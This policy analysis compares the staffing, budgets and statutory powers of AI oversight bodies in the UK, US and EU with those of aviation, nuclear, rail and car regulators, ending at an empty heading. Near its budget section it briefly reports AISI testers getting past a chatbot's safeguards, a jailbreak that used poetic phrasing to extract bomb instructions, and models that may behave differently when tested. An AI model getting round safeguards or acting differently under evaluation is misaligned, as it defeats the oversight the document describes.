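# How much staff and legal authority AI oversight bodies need to be effective

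## What is an AI oversight body, and when is it effective?

An AI oversight body is a public organisation that tests, supervises or regulates the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not the law gives it power over them. Governments began to create such bodies in 2023, mostly out of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some have hundreds of staff and can fine a company, while others have a few dozen people and see only what companies agree to show them. People still disagree about how many staff and how much legal authority the work requires, but governments faced the same question long before AI with public inspectors for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines, banks and factories.

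In these industries, the inspectors usually do not run what they inspect. The National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021), a guide from the UK's public spending watchdog, separates regulation from government's own services because a regulator has to change the behaviour of people and organisations that government does not directly control. The regulator sets rules, gathers evidence about whether companies meet them, judges that evidence, and gets faults corrected. For restaurant kitchens in England, for example, the Food Standards Agency makes the hygiene policy. A food safety officer from the local council visits, looks at how the kitchen stores and prepares food, and decides how risky the business is. If the kitchen is bad enough, the council can make the owner clean it or close it. The restaurant remains responsible for safe food throughout.

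Much of the evidence in AI oversight comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. For example, an auditor might first choose or build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which a model gets a score. This requires people who understand both the software and the danger at issue, such as biological weapons. The auditor then runs the model through the benchmark, often with a good deal of engineering work, and uses the scores to decide whether the model needs more tests or some correction. The paper leaves out enforcement for brevity, but the list of tasks should also include remediation, the correction of a fault that an oversight body has found, because a report doesn't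 change the model unless someone acts on it.

### Four kinds of body

Few organisations do all of this work, and the ones that share it out do so in different ways.

A testing institute does little more than gather and judge evidence. The best-known example is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It evaluates models that companies agree to share. It does not issue licences, so it has none to withdraw if a company ignores its findings.

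A regulator with enforcement powers handles everything from setting rules to imposing penalties. Under 2014 legislation, for example, commercial gambling in Great Britain is in effect illegal without a licence from the Gambling Commission, so gambling companies have to deal with the Commission to stay in business. The closest equivalent in AI is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

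The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes and other transport accidents, publishes what it considers the probable cause, and recommends changes. Airlines, manufacturers and even the aviation regulator can decline its recommendations, so its influence depends on the quality of its reports. Because the Board is separate from the regulator, it is free to conclude that the regulator was part of the cause.

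Another arrangement is private auditing under public supervision. In the United States, private bodies collect and judge the evidence on radio-frequency devices, and the public authority checks those bodies instead of the devices, because there are far too many kinds of device for officials to examine each one. Only the supervising authority is an oversight body in the sense used above.

Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where four things were high: the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying companies' claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Aviation and nuclear plant cybersecurity scored high on these measures, while accounting and radio devices scored low. Public bodies also did more of the auditing in concentrated markets, since they can inspect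 a handful of large firms more easily than thousands of small ones. The comparison did not measure whether the regimes worked, so it is weak evidence about where governments should use their own inspectors.

### Statutory power, voluntary arrangements and delegated checking

A statutory power is one that a legislature gives a body by law, so companies must comply. It may be the power to demand data, enter a building, investigate, refuse a licence or impose a penalty, and a body can have one of these without the others. In a voluntary arrangement, a company agrees to provide access, allow testing or make a commitment, and may later withdraw.

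*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. It points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law, even though companies face no penalty for ignoring it. A statute can create a duty whose operation depends on rules that officials haven't written yet. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a law, but it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Knowing that a country has an AI law is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone can compel a developer to act.

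Delegated checking means that a regulator hands inspections or approvals to the company itself or to a private body. Writers use "delegated authority" both for this and for the power a legislature gives a regulator. For example, the US Congress delegates the authority to certify aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which expands what the FAA can do. The FAA in turn delegates some of the checking to employees of manufacturers such as Boeing, which reduces what its own staff do. An argument for "more delegated authority" could mean either. It is clearer to call what the legislature gives the regulator "statutory power" and what the regulator gives the company "delegated checking".

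An oversight body can also have resources without enough authority, or authority without enough resources, and Britain's National Audit Office has documented both. The National Food Crime Unit, part of the Food Standards Agency, received resources in 2018 to tackle food fraud, but it lacked the full range of investigative powers and had to work through police forces. Only new legislation could change that. The Gambling Commission had the opposite problem. Its powers grew in 2014, and online and mobile gambling came to account for 83% of its penalties over five years. The Commission knew it was short of people who understood cryptocurrency and addictive technologies, but it could not raise the licence fees that fund its work to pay for them. These are only two cases, and neither comes with an estimate of how much fraud or harm went unchecked as a result, but they suggest that staff and powers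 cannot simply substitute for each other.

### What "effective" could mean

Nuclear regulators have thought about what makes an oversight body effective for longer than most. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009), a collection of guidance booklets by senior regulators, treats authority and resources as prerequisites. A regulator that has both is effective when it makes sure that operators keep their plants acceptably safe, maintains its own competence, acts to stop safety from slipping, works promptly and at reasonable cost, keeps the confidence of operators, the public and the government, and continues to improve. By this definition, a big budget and a strong statute make effectiveness possible but don't show that a regulator is effective.

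For an AI body, "effective" could mean that fewer accidents happen, that the body finds faults, that companies fix them, that decisions come in time to matter, or that the public trusts the result. These goals can conflict. A body that clears every new model within a week may find very few faults, and companies may fix few of the many faults that a testing institute finds. Confidence is the hardest goal to judge by, since the nuclear definition includes the confidence of the supervised companies, and a company may be most confident in a regulator that never makes demands of it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees, could raise companies' confidence while safety got worse.

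The number of accidents is a poor measure of an oversight body's effectiveness, even though everyone ultimately wants fewer of them. The National Audit Office's *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016) gives several reasons. Companies, not the regulator, deliver the outcomes, and events outside anyone's control affect them. Results may take years to appear, and problems can stay hidden in the meantime. British banks improperly sold payment protection insurance for years before the scale became clear, and even then the number of complaints was an imperfect guide to current conduct, because people were complaining about old sales.

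A regulator's effectiveness is also hard to judge when the event it is meant to prevent is rare. Suppose that an industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, and that a good regulator would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% without the regulator and about 95% with it. Because a decade without a catastrophe is likely in either case, it is almost no evidence of whether the regulator is effective. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

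Commercial aviation partly avoids this problem because airlines operate so many flights that even rare failures leave a record. The problem is greater for nuclear power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that its member countries disagreed about whether a regulator should make operators improve safety continuously or only maintain it. The agency concluded that the actual level of safety was probably much the same everywhere, but that this was hard to prove in numbers. The problem is greater still for frontier AI, because there are few developers, the models change within months, and some of the most feared events have never happened.

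Counts of what an oversight body does, such as inspections made or violations found, can be a misleading measure of its effectiveness. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation to which most rich democracies belong, warns against relying on them in its toolkit on inspections. An inspectorate that judges itself by the violations it detects has an incentive to keep compliance low, because widespread rule-breaking gives it more to detect. Even accurate counts can fail to measure what matters. The UK's Pensions Regulator reported for 2014–15 that pension trustees had passed 17,385 modules of its online training, against a target of 13,000, but this figure does not show whether pensions are safe. In its next annual report, the regulator listed its own performance separately from outcomes such as whether scheme members receive the benefits they were promised.

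The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency makes a similar distinction for nuclear regulators. Direct indicators measure the regulator's own performance, while indirect indicators are based on companies' safety records. Regulators from nine countries tried a set of direct indicators and found them useful, with some cautions. AI oversight bodies have little indirect evidence, so they will have to rely mainly on direct measures: how many serious faults the body found, how many the company corrected, and how long the corrections took. These measures don't show how many faults the body missed, which remains unknown unless someone plants faults to test whether inspectors find them, or the missed ones come to light later.

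### From a fault to its correction

Staff and authority do different jobs, and a simple calculation helps to show how they combine. For an oversight body to get a fault corrected, three things have to happen. The fault has to be visible with the access that the body has. The staff have to find it. And the company has to be under an obligation to act. The chance of correction is then

chance that the fault is visible × chance that staff find it × chance that the company must act.

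The numbers below are invented. The first row might describe a testing institute with decent access, a stretched staff and little legal authority.

| Case | Visible | Staff find it | Company must act | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Many more staff | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | about 0.22 |
| Much stronger powers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.65 |

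At the starting point, the body gets about one fault in eight corrected. Hiring enough people to find nine in ten visible faults nearly doubles that, while raising the obligation to the same level triples it. Strengthening powers helps more only because they began as the weakest factor. If the 0.5 and the 0.3 were swapped, so that the body had fair powers and very few people, hiring would help more. Whatever the numbers, the result cannot exceed the weakest factor. With the last factor at 0.3, no amount of hiring or access can raise the result above 0.3. A body with sweeping powers but no competent staff is limited in the same way.

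The calculation is too simple. It leaves out the faults that a company repairs by choice, which may be most of them under a voluntary arrangement, and the faults that a company never creates because it expects an inspection.

It also leaves out how the factors affect each other. A legal power to demand documents exposes more faults and also makes companies act on them. Good staff strengthen companies' obligation to act, because an order backed by solid evidence is more likely to survive an appeal. Strengthening one factor can also weaken another. A company that lets a testing institute in by agreement may narrow the institute's access after an embarrassing finding, and a company that fears fines may write less down.

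Faults also differ from one another, and averages hide this. Suppose visibility is still 0.8 and half of all faults are easy ones, which staff have a 0.9 chance of finding and the company then has a 0.5 chance of being required to fix. The other half lie deep in the model, and for these both chances are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, as in the first row of the table, but the body now gets about 18% of all faults corrected instead of 12%. It gets fewer than 1% of the deep faults corrected, so the higher overall figure is misleading if most dangerous faults are deep.

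## What staff, money and powers do AI oversight bodies have now?

The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that works on frontier AI. AISI in London and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, both rely on companies agreeing to be tested. On 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office in Brussels gained the power to investigate and fine developers.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
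|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 technical, perhaps 110 to 120 in all (May 2026) | Money for roughly 30 to 40 people (fiscal 2026); no headcount on its official page | 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety (July 2026) |
| Annual money | About £66 million, or $88 million (2026) | $10 million (November 2026), plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
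| Legal basis | Government decision, with no statute of its own | Government decision, with no authorisation from Congress | EU AI Act |
| Can demand information? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can test without consent? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can order changes? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can fine? | No | No | Yes, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

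### The British and American testing institutes

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI at a summit in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has reported more than 100 technical staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, says AISI and similar organisations have six to ten technical employees for each person in a support role. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 110 to 117, close enough to the newspaper's figure that the difference matters little.

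AISI has put its funding at about £66 million a year. The New York Times reported £360 million (about $480 million) in British government backing, which must therefore cover several years. The newspaper set this beside the $10 million that the American centre was due to receive in 2026, but the resulting ratio of 48 to 1 overstates the gap in annual spending. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the American centre's annual budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which fits the £66 million figure.

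Despite this funding, AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies trained and built their leading models.

The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

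Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. In an April 2026 letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), members of the House of Representatives explained that the centre's $10 million is part of the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. Some accounts mistakenly give the $55 million as the centre's own funding.

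IFP gives the centre's operating budget as about $15 million. This includes about $5 million from a $10 million loan, which IFP spreads over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The centre won the loan in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which funds technology improvements at federal agencies. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) listed the loan's purposes as evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, guidance, and technical research. GAO, Congress's auditor, confirms the amount and date.

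From February 2024, the fund that made the loan required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Under that rule, the centre must repay at least $5 million, which is half of what Congress gives it in a year. IFP also spread the loan over two years that ended in September 2026, so the $10 million a year from Congress is the better guide to what the centre can count on now.

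The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, NIST (2026) told its advisers. But in early December the whole federal government was still running on temporary funding that would expire after 11 December, and negotiators were discussing an extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Temporary funding normally keeps an agency near its previous level, so the centre might not receive any increase until well into 2027.

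The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has no headcount, but the budget allows a rough estimate. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 technical employees and $15 million for about 43, if the centre spent money on nothing else. Spending on computing and outside contracts reduces these numbers, while hiring cheaper junior staff increases them. Other organisations may also pay some of the people who work there. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, the centre was looking for guest researchers and nonprofit partners, as well as federal employees, to help with 17 tasks from the White House's AI plan. Even with the loan, its budget came to less than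 $1 million per task.

According to its official page, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assesses foreign systems, and helps write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. A centre that small has to choose among these jobs. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

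The US government can compel AI companies to act, but this centre does not hold those powers. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, then lifted them by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Earlier that month, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (through the defence secretary) and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of developing the classified tests that determine which models it covers. It also rules out any mandatory licence (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026). Most of the people in Washington whose main job is testing models therefore have no power to restrict them.

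### What H.R. 9363 would change

The executive branch created the American centre, and Congress had never formally authorised it as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary can therefore rename, redirect or close it. H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require the secretary to maintain such a centre under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

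The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre a legal footing but no legal power over companies. The centre would test American models through voluntary agreements, and its director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

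Companies will probably share more if they know that their documents cannot be used against them in an enforcement case. But a state regulator could not act on what a company had told the federal testers, even if it revealed a serious fault. The bill might expose more faults, but it would not oblige companies to correct them and could make it harder for others to force them to.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, but Congress would have to appropriate the money in a separate law. The commerce secretary could recruit up to 15 technical experts for the centre outside the usual civil service rules and pay each of them as much as the vice president earns. The secretary could also hire as many ordinary employees as the budget allowed. The whole section would expire five years after it became law.

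Obernolte thought his own bill allowed too little money and too few experts. When the House Science Committee considered it on 25 June 2026, he offered one amendment to raise the authorised funding to $100 million a year and another to remove the limit on the number of experts. He withdrew both and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount or the right number. The committee then approved the bill unanimously. The bill came from an earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million a year for three years.

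The bill has not become law. As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that the committee had approved had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them with the rest of the package for a vote in December. The new Congress begins in January, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. H.R. 9363 had support from both parties in committee, so a new version may well do better than most bills that run out of time. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they will control the committees and may want a stronger bill.

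### The EU AI Office

Staff counts for the EU AI Office varied in 2026, mostly because people were counting different teams. A Commission official gave the most exact figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. In the same article, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is almost exactly the size of the regulation and compliance team without the AI safety team.

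Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen gave her figures between Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 and the start of the office's powers in August, so the July figures are probably more recent. The drop in safety unit staff from over 40 to 38 could be due to turnover or a different way of counting.

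Touzet's figure seems too low as a count of the people available for enforcement. To enforce rules on frontier models, the office needs people who can judge whether a company has broken the rules and people who can test the models. The two teams that do this work have 72 people, about half of the office's staff. Counting all 145 staff would be too high, because the other four teams have other work.

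The Commission has also proposed 38 new enforcement posts, separate from the existing AI safety team, which also has 38 people. At the end of July, the new posts were still a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If all the posts are filled and go to the two most relevant teams, their combined staff will grow from 72 to 110, about the size of AISI.

Even then, the comparison with AISI would overstate the EU AI Office's capacity, because its staff have more to cover. The office supervises every provider of general-purpose models in the EU market, including those whose models are far from the frontier. It checks their documentation, copyright policies and summaries of training data. Where a company builds a product on its own model, or where the AI is part of a very large online platform, the office also enforces the bans on harmful uses and the rules on labelling AI content. The European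 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and staff have to read those submissions.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, an Oxford professor is its lead scientific adviser, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the office's parent department in the Commission. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, though the Commission has warned that this depends on whether member states give them enough resources. Advisers can help with hard technical questions, but they do not replace staff who can spend months on one company.

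The clearest difference between the EU AI Office and the testing institutes is that companies must now answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The office has had these powers for only a few months. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and she wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It may have little choice but to do so, since it has 72 people for all of this work.

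### American states and other countries

States now hold some of the legal authority that the American centre lacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties in court. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives much of the oversight work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same month, adds an annual audit by an independent private body.

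Administering these laws takes fewer staff than running a testing institute, and they need different skills. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies what they report. For this, a state needs a few people who can tell when an incident report is incomplete, or when a company's published plan does not match what its models can do. In Illinois, private auditors will do more of this checking, and state staff will have to judge whether the auditors are competent.

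The states' capacity is hard to measure because the work sits inside departments with much larger jobs. California's Office of Emergency Services also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Their total staff and budgets don't show how many people can assess a frontier developer's safety plan. California's office has at least one such person, Michael Chen, who joined after working on the Carnegie report at Oxford. One hire is limited evidence of capacity, but the job might need only a handful of specialists, so each one matters.

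Congress could also take some of this work away. The FRONTIER Act, the part of Obernolte's package that deals with catastrophic risk, was meant to replace the three states' frontier safety laws with a federal one. In November, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the package with him, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Until that is settled, a state that builds a specialist team can't know whether the team will have a law to enforce.

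Headcounts are also hard to compare for China. Its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, polices the whole Chinese internet. Under rules from 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. This gives Chinese officials a power over the release of models that AISI and CAISI lack. But they use it to control political content as well as to prevent accidents, so even an exact count of the people involved would not be comparable with a count of safety testers.

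Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI, and China has one too, separate from its regulator. Australia's opened in 2026, after AISI's chief technology officer visited to advise the government. AISI is one of the largest and best funded of these bodies, so having a hundred or so specialists is not typical.

### Budgets compared with company spending

All of these budgets are tiny compared with what the AI companies spend. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That model is now several generations old, yet it cost more than AISI spends in a year and more than CAISI would receive in ten years at its present level of funding. The companies also pay their staff far more. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI pays its staff at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth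 several million dollars at AI companies. CAISI's entire appropriation would pay for only five people at $2 million each.

These ratios matter when an oversight body has to buy what the companies buy. It competes with them for a small number of researchers and needs some of the same expensive computing. It cannot repeat a company's training run to find the source of a fault, so for such questions it has to rely on what the company shows it. No plausible increase in CAISSI's budget would change that.

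But finding a fault in a model can cost far less than building the model. In 2026 AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Academics in Italy got bomb-related instructions out of a model by writing their requests as poetry. These faults are probably among the easier ones to find. Detecting a model's tendency to behave differently during a test, for example, could take much more time, computing and access.

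The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. Much of AI companies' spending goes on data centres to serve their customers. If a company doubled its data centres but released the same number of models, the ratio would look much worse, although testers would have no more models to examine. It would be more useful to compare a body's budget with the cost of properly testing each important model before its release. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a government could perhaps afford that testing even if it could not match the companies' total spending.

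A budget ratio also leaves out legal power. In 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million, more than ten times AISI's annual budget, under the Digital Markets Act, a different law from the AI Act. The maximum fine under the AI Act can rise with a company's turnover, so the EU AI Office's leverage over a company can grow with the company even if the office's budget does not. The office still needs enough staff to prove a breach, and the company can afford many more lawyers to dispute it.

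## How large are safety regulators in rail, aviation and other industries?

Most safety regulators in older industries are much larger than the AI bodies. The FAA has about 43,000 staff, nearly 400 times as many as AISI, but most of them help to run air traffic control rather than oversee the industry. The part of the FAA comparable to AISI, which supervises airlines and aircraft manufacturers, makes up about a sixth of the agency.

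### Safety staff and whole agencies

The table shows staffing at four American regulators in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Most of the figures are full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time workers as one. The administration has asked Congress for different numbers for 2027, but agencies are still running on temporary funding, so the 2026 figures are a better guide to current staffing.

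| Regulator | Whole agency | Safety staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 43,331 FTE | 7,477 people (January 2026) | $1.80 billion for safety oversight |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 2,802 FTE | 1,698 FTE on reactor safety | $502 million for reactor safety |
| Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | 1,010 FTE | 667 FTE in the safety office | $265 million, shared with other offices |
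| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 590 FTE | No separate count | $1.45 billion, mostly grants |

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* puts the staff of the agency's safety arm at 7,477. Inspectors and engineers make up 64% of the staff, or roughly 4,750 people. The rest include data analysts, trainers and administrators. The agency's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* put the safety arm's funding at about 13% of the agency's operations spending.

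Railroads have a much smaller regulator. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* list 667 FTE in the safety office, and the agency has more than 370 railroad safety inspectors. Most of the agency's other staff manage grants, including a $70 billion portfolio of construction projects, or work in law and finance. The "safety and operations" account pays some of these staff as well as the inspectors, so its $265 million total overstates spending on safety.

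The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists 1,698 people working on reactor safety, with 1,380 on operating reactors and 317 on new ones. It lists another 463 who supervise nuclear materials and waste, and 574 in corporate support.

NHTSA writes safety standards for cars, investigates defects and oversees automated driving. It is the only one of the four agencies that already regulates a large AI application. It has 590 staff, but they also run programmes on drivers' behaviour and set fuel economy rules, so the number who work on vehicle safety may be lower, and the number who understand automated driving must be much lower.

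Even a count of specialists can overstate an agency's capacity. The Federal Railroad Administration announced that it would increase the number of inspectors who monitor railroad bridges from fewer than 10 to more than 160 by training federal and state track inspectors to look at bridges as well. The training may be valuable, but these inspectors still have to look at track, and the agency did not gain 150 people. An AI oversight body could also increase its number of "safety evaluators" by training existing inspectors who keep their other duties.

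### Cuts and growth in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has reduced the federal workforce by removing probationary employees, offering deferred resignations and laying people off. NHTSA lost a larger share of its staff than most transport agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) shows a 23% fall, from 762 full-time equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 to 590 in 2026, and the administration wants 544 in 2027. Even before the cuts, NHTSA had named its resources and workforce among the reasons it might miss Congress's deadlines for rules and research.

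The railroad regulator shrank by 9% over the same year, from 1,112 FTE to 1,010. The cuts mostly fell on staff other than railroad inspectors, whose number is at a record level. The agency's request for 2027 would increase its safety office from 667 FTE to 684 while reducing the whole agency to 997.

At the FAA, by contrast, total staff hardly changed, and the agency plans to grow by about 980 FTE in 2027, mainly by hiring air traffic controllers. But its safety arm lost 424 inspectors in fiscal 2025 and hired 338. The safety arm planned to hire 351 in 2026, enough to reverse the decline if departures return to their usual level. Replacing an experienced inspector is slow, though, because the job requires a previous career in aviation, and the average recruit to the safety arm is 46.

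Someone who looked only at agency totals would conclude that rail safety had lost inspectors and aviation safety had not.

The NRC's proposed staff cuts would directly affect its safety work. The agency requested 2,606 FTE for 2027, 7% below 2026 and 18% below 2018, and 104 of the 196 lost FTE would come from work on operating reactors. It attributes part of the reduction to more efficient licensing and oversight under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the building of advanced reactors. *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that senators questioned the five commissioners about departures and recruitment in May, and that some wondered whether a smaller agency could keep its standards. The commissioners cannot easily prove that standards would hold, because serious reactor accidents are so rare.

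When the US health department announced in March 2025 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would lose about 3,500 employees, it said the cuts would spare the people who review drugs and medical devices. Protecting specialists is difficult, because reviewers and inspectors rely on other staff. At the FAA's safety arm, about 27% of employees do supporting work such as data analysis, training and finance. If those jobs were cut, inspectors would have to do some of this work themselves or go without it.

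### The same regulators on different scales

A regulator with 7,000 safety staff may still have too few if it supervises enough aircraft. Staff numbers can be divided by workload to account for this, but there are several ways to measure workload, and they rank regulators differently.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has 7,477 safety staff overseeing 308,793 registered aircraft, or about 41 aircraft each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has 1,380 staff working on the country's roughly 95 operating reactors, or between 14 and 15 staff per reactor. Counting all 2,802 of the commission's staff raises the ratio to nearly 30 per reactor.

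For railroads, the length of the network is a reasonable substitute for the number of products. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026), a paper from the railroads' trade association, gives 57,536 route-miles as just over 40% of the network. This implies a total of about 140,000 miles, or about 210 miles for each of the 667 safety staff and 380 for each inspector.

American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth about $35 billion at $45 per megawatt-hour. The NRC therefore has about 39 staff on operating reactors for every billion dollars of revenue.

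The table below repeats these calculations for all four regulators. The numbers of vehicles, reactors, railroads, carmakers and nuclear operators are round estimates, and so are the revenues: $300 billion for airlines and civil aircraft makers, $90 billion for railroads and $750 billion for new cars. These estimates could be wrong by a fifth or more without changing the regulators' order on any scale where they can be ranked, with one exception: aviation and rail are so close per company that a smaller error could reverse their order.

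| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Rail | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff counted | 7,477 | 1,380 | 667 | 590 |
| Per company | 0.9 | about 70 | 0.8 | about 30 |
| Per product or site | 1 per 41 aircraft | 14 to 15 per reactor | 1 per 210 miles | 1 per 500,000 vehicles |
| Per $1 billion of revenue | 25 | 39 | 7 | 0.8 |

Aviation has the most safety regulation staff and cars have the fewest. Relative to industry revenue, nuclear power has more staff than aviation, and cars are still last. Car safety ranks second in staff per company, because about 20 large carmakers sell nearly all new cars in the United States, while the FAA, the aviation regulator, oversees 7,066 air operators and 1,312 approved manufacturers. This doesn't mean that NHTSA, the car safety regulator, is generously staffed, and the calculation leaves out the many smaller firms that make trailers, tyres and child seats.

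The revenue scale has a different weakness because it depends on prices. If the price of electricity rose from $45 to $60 per megawatt-hour, the NRC's ratio would fall from 39 to about 30, even with the same reactors and inspectors. Revenue is a better guide to what an industry could afford to contribute to its own oversight than to how much oversight it needs.

Averages per company also don't show how regulators distribute their staff. At the end of fiscal 2025, the FAA had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft, 980 for airlines and 1,616 for general aviation, which is mostly private and small commercial flying. General aviation gets the most inspectors because it has so many aircraft, pilots and small businesses. The FAA's inspection team for large-aircraft manufacturing, a concentrated part of the industry, is about the size of an AI testing institute.

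Regulators of large technology companies also differ widely in how many staff they have per service. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has several hundred people to enforce an online safety law that covers more than 100,000 services, or fewer than one person for every hundred services. The European Commission had between 100 and 200 people in 2025 to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It directly supervised about 25 very large platforms and search engines, so it had roughly four to eight people per service. The Commission can concentrate its staff because national regulators are responsible for most smaller platforms, while Ofcom has to choose which of its 100,000 services to focus on.

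### Why some industries have more staff

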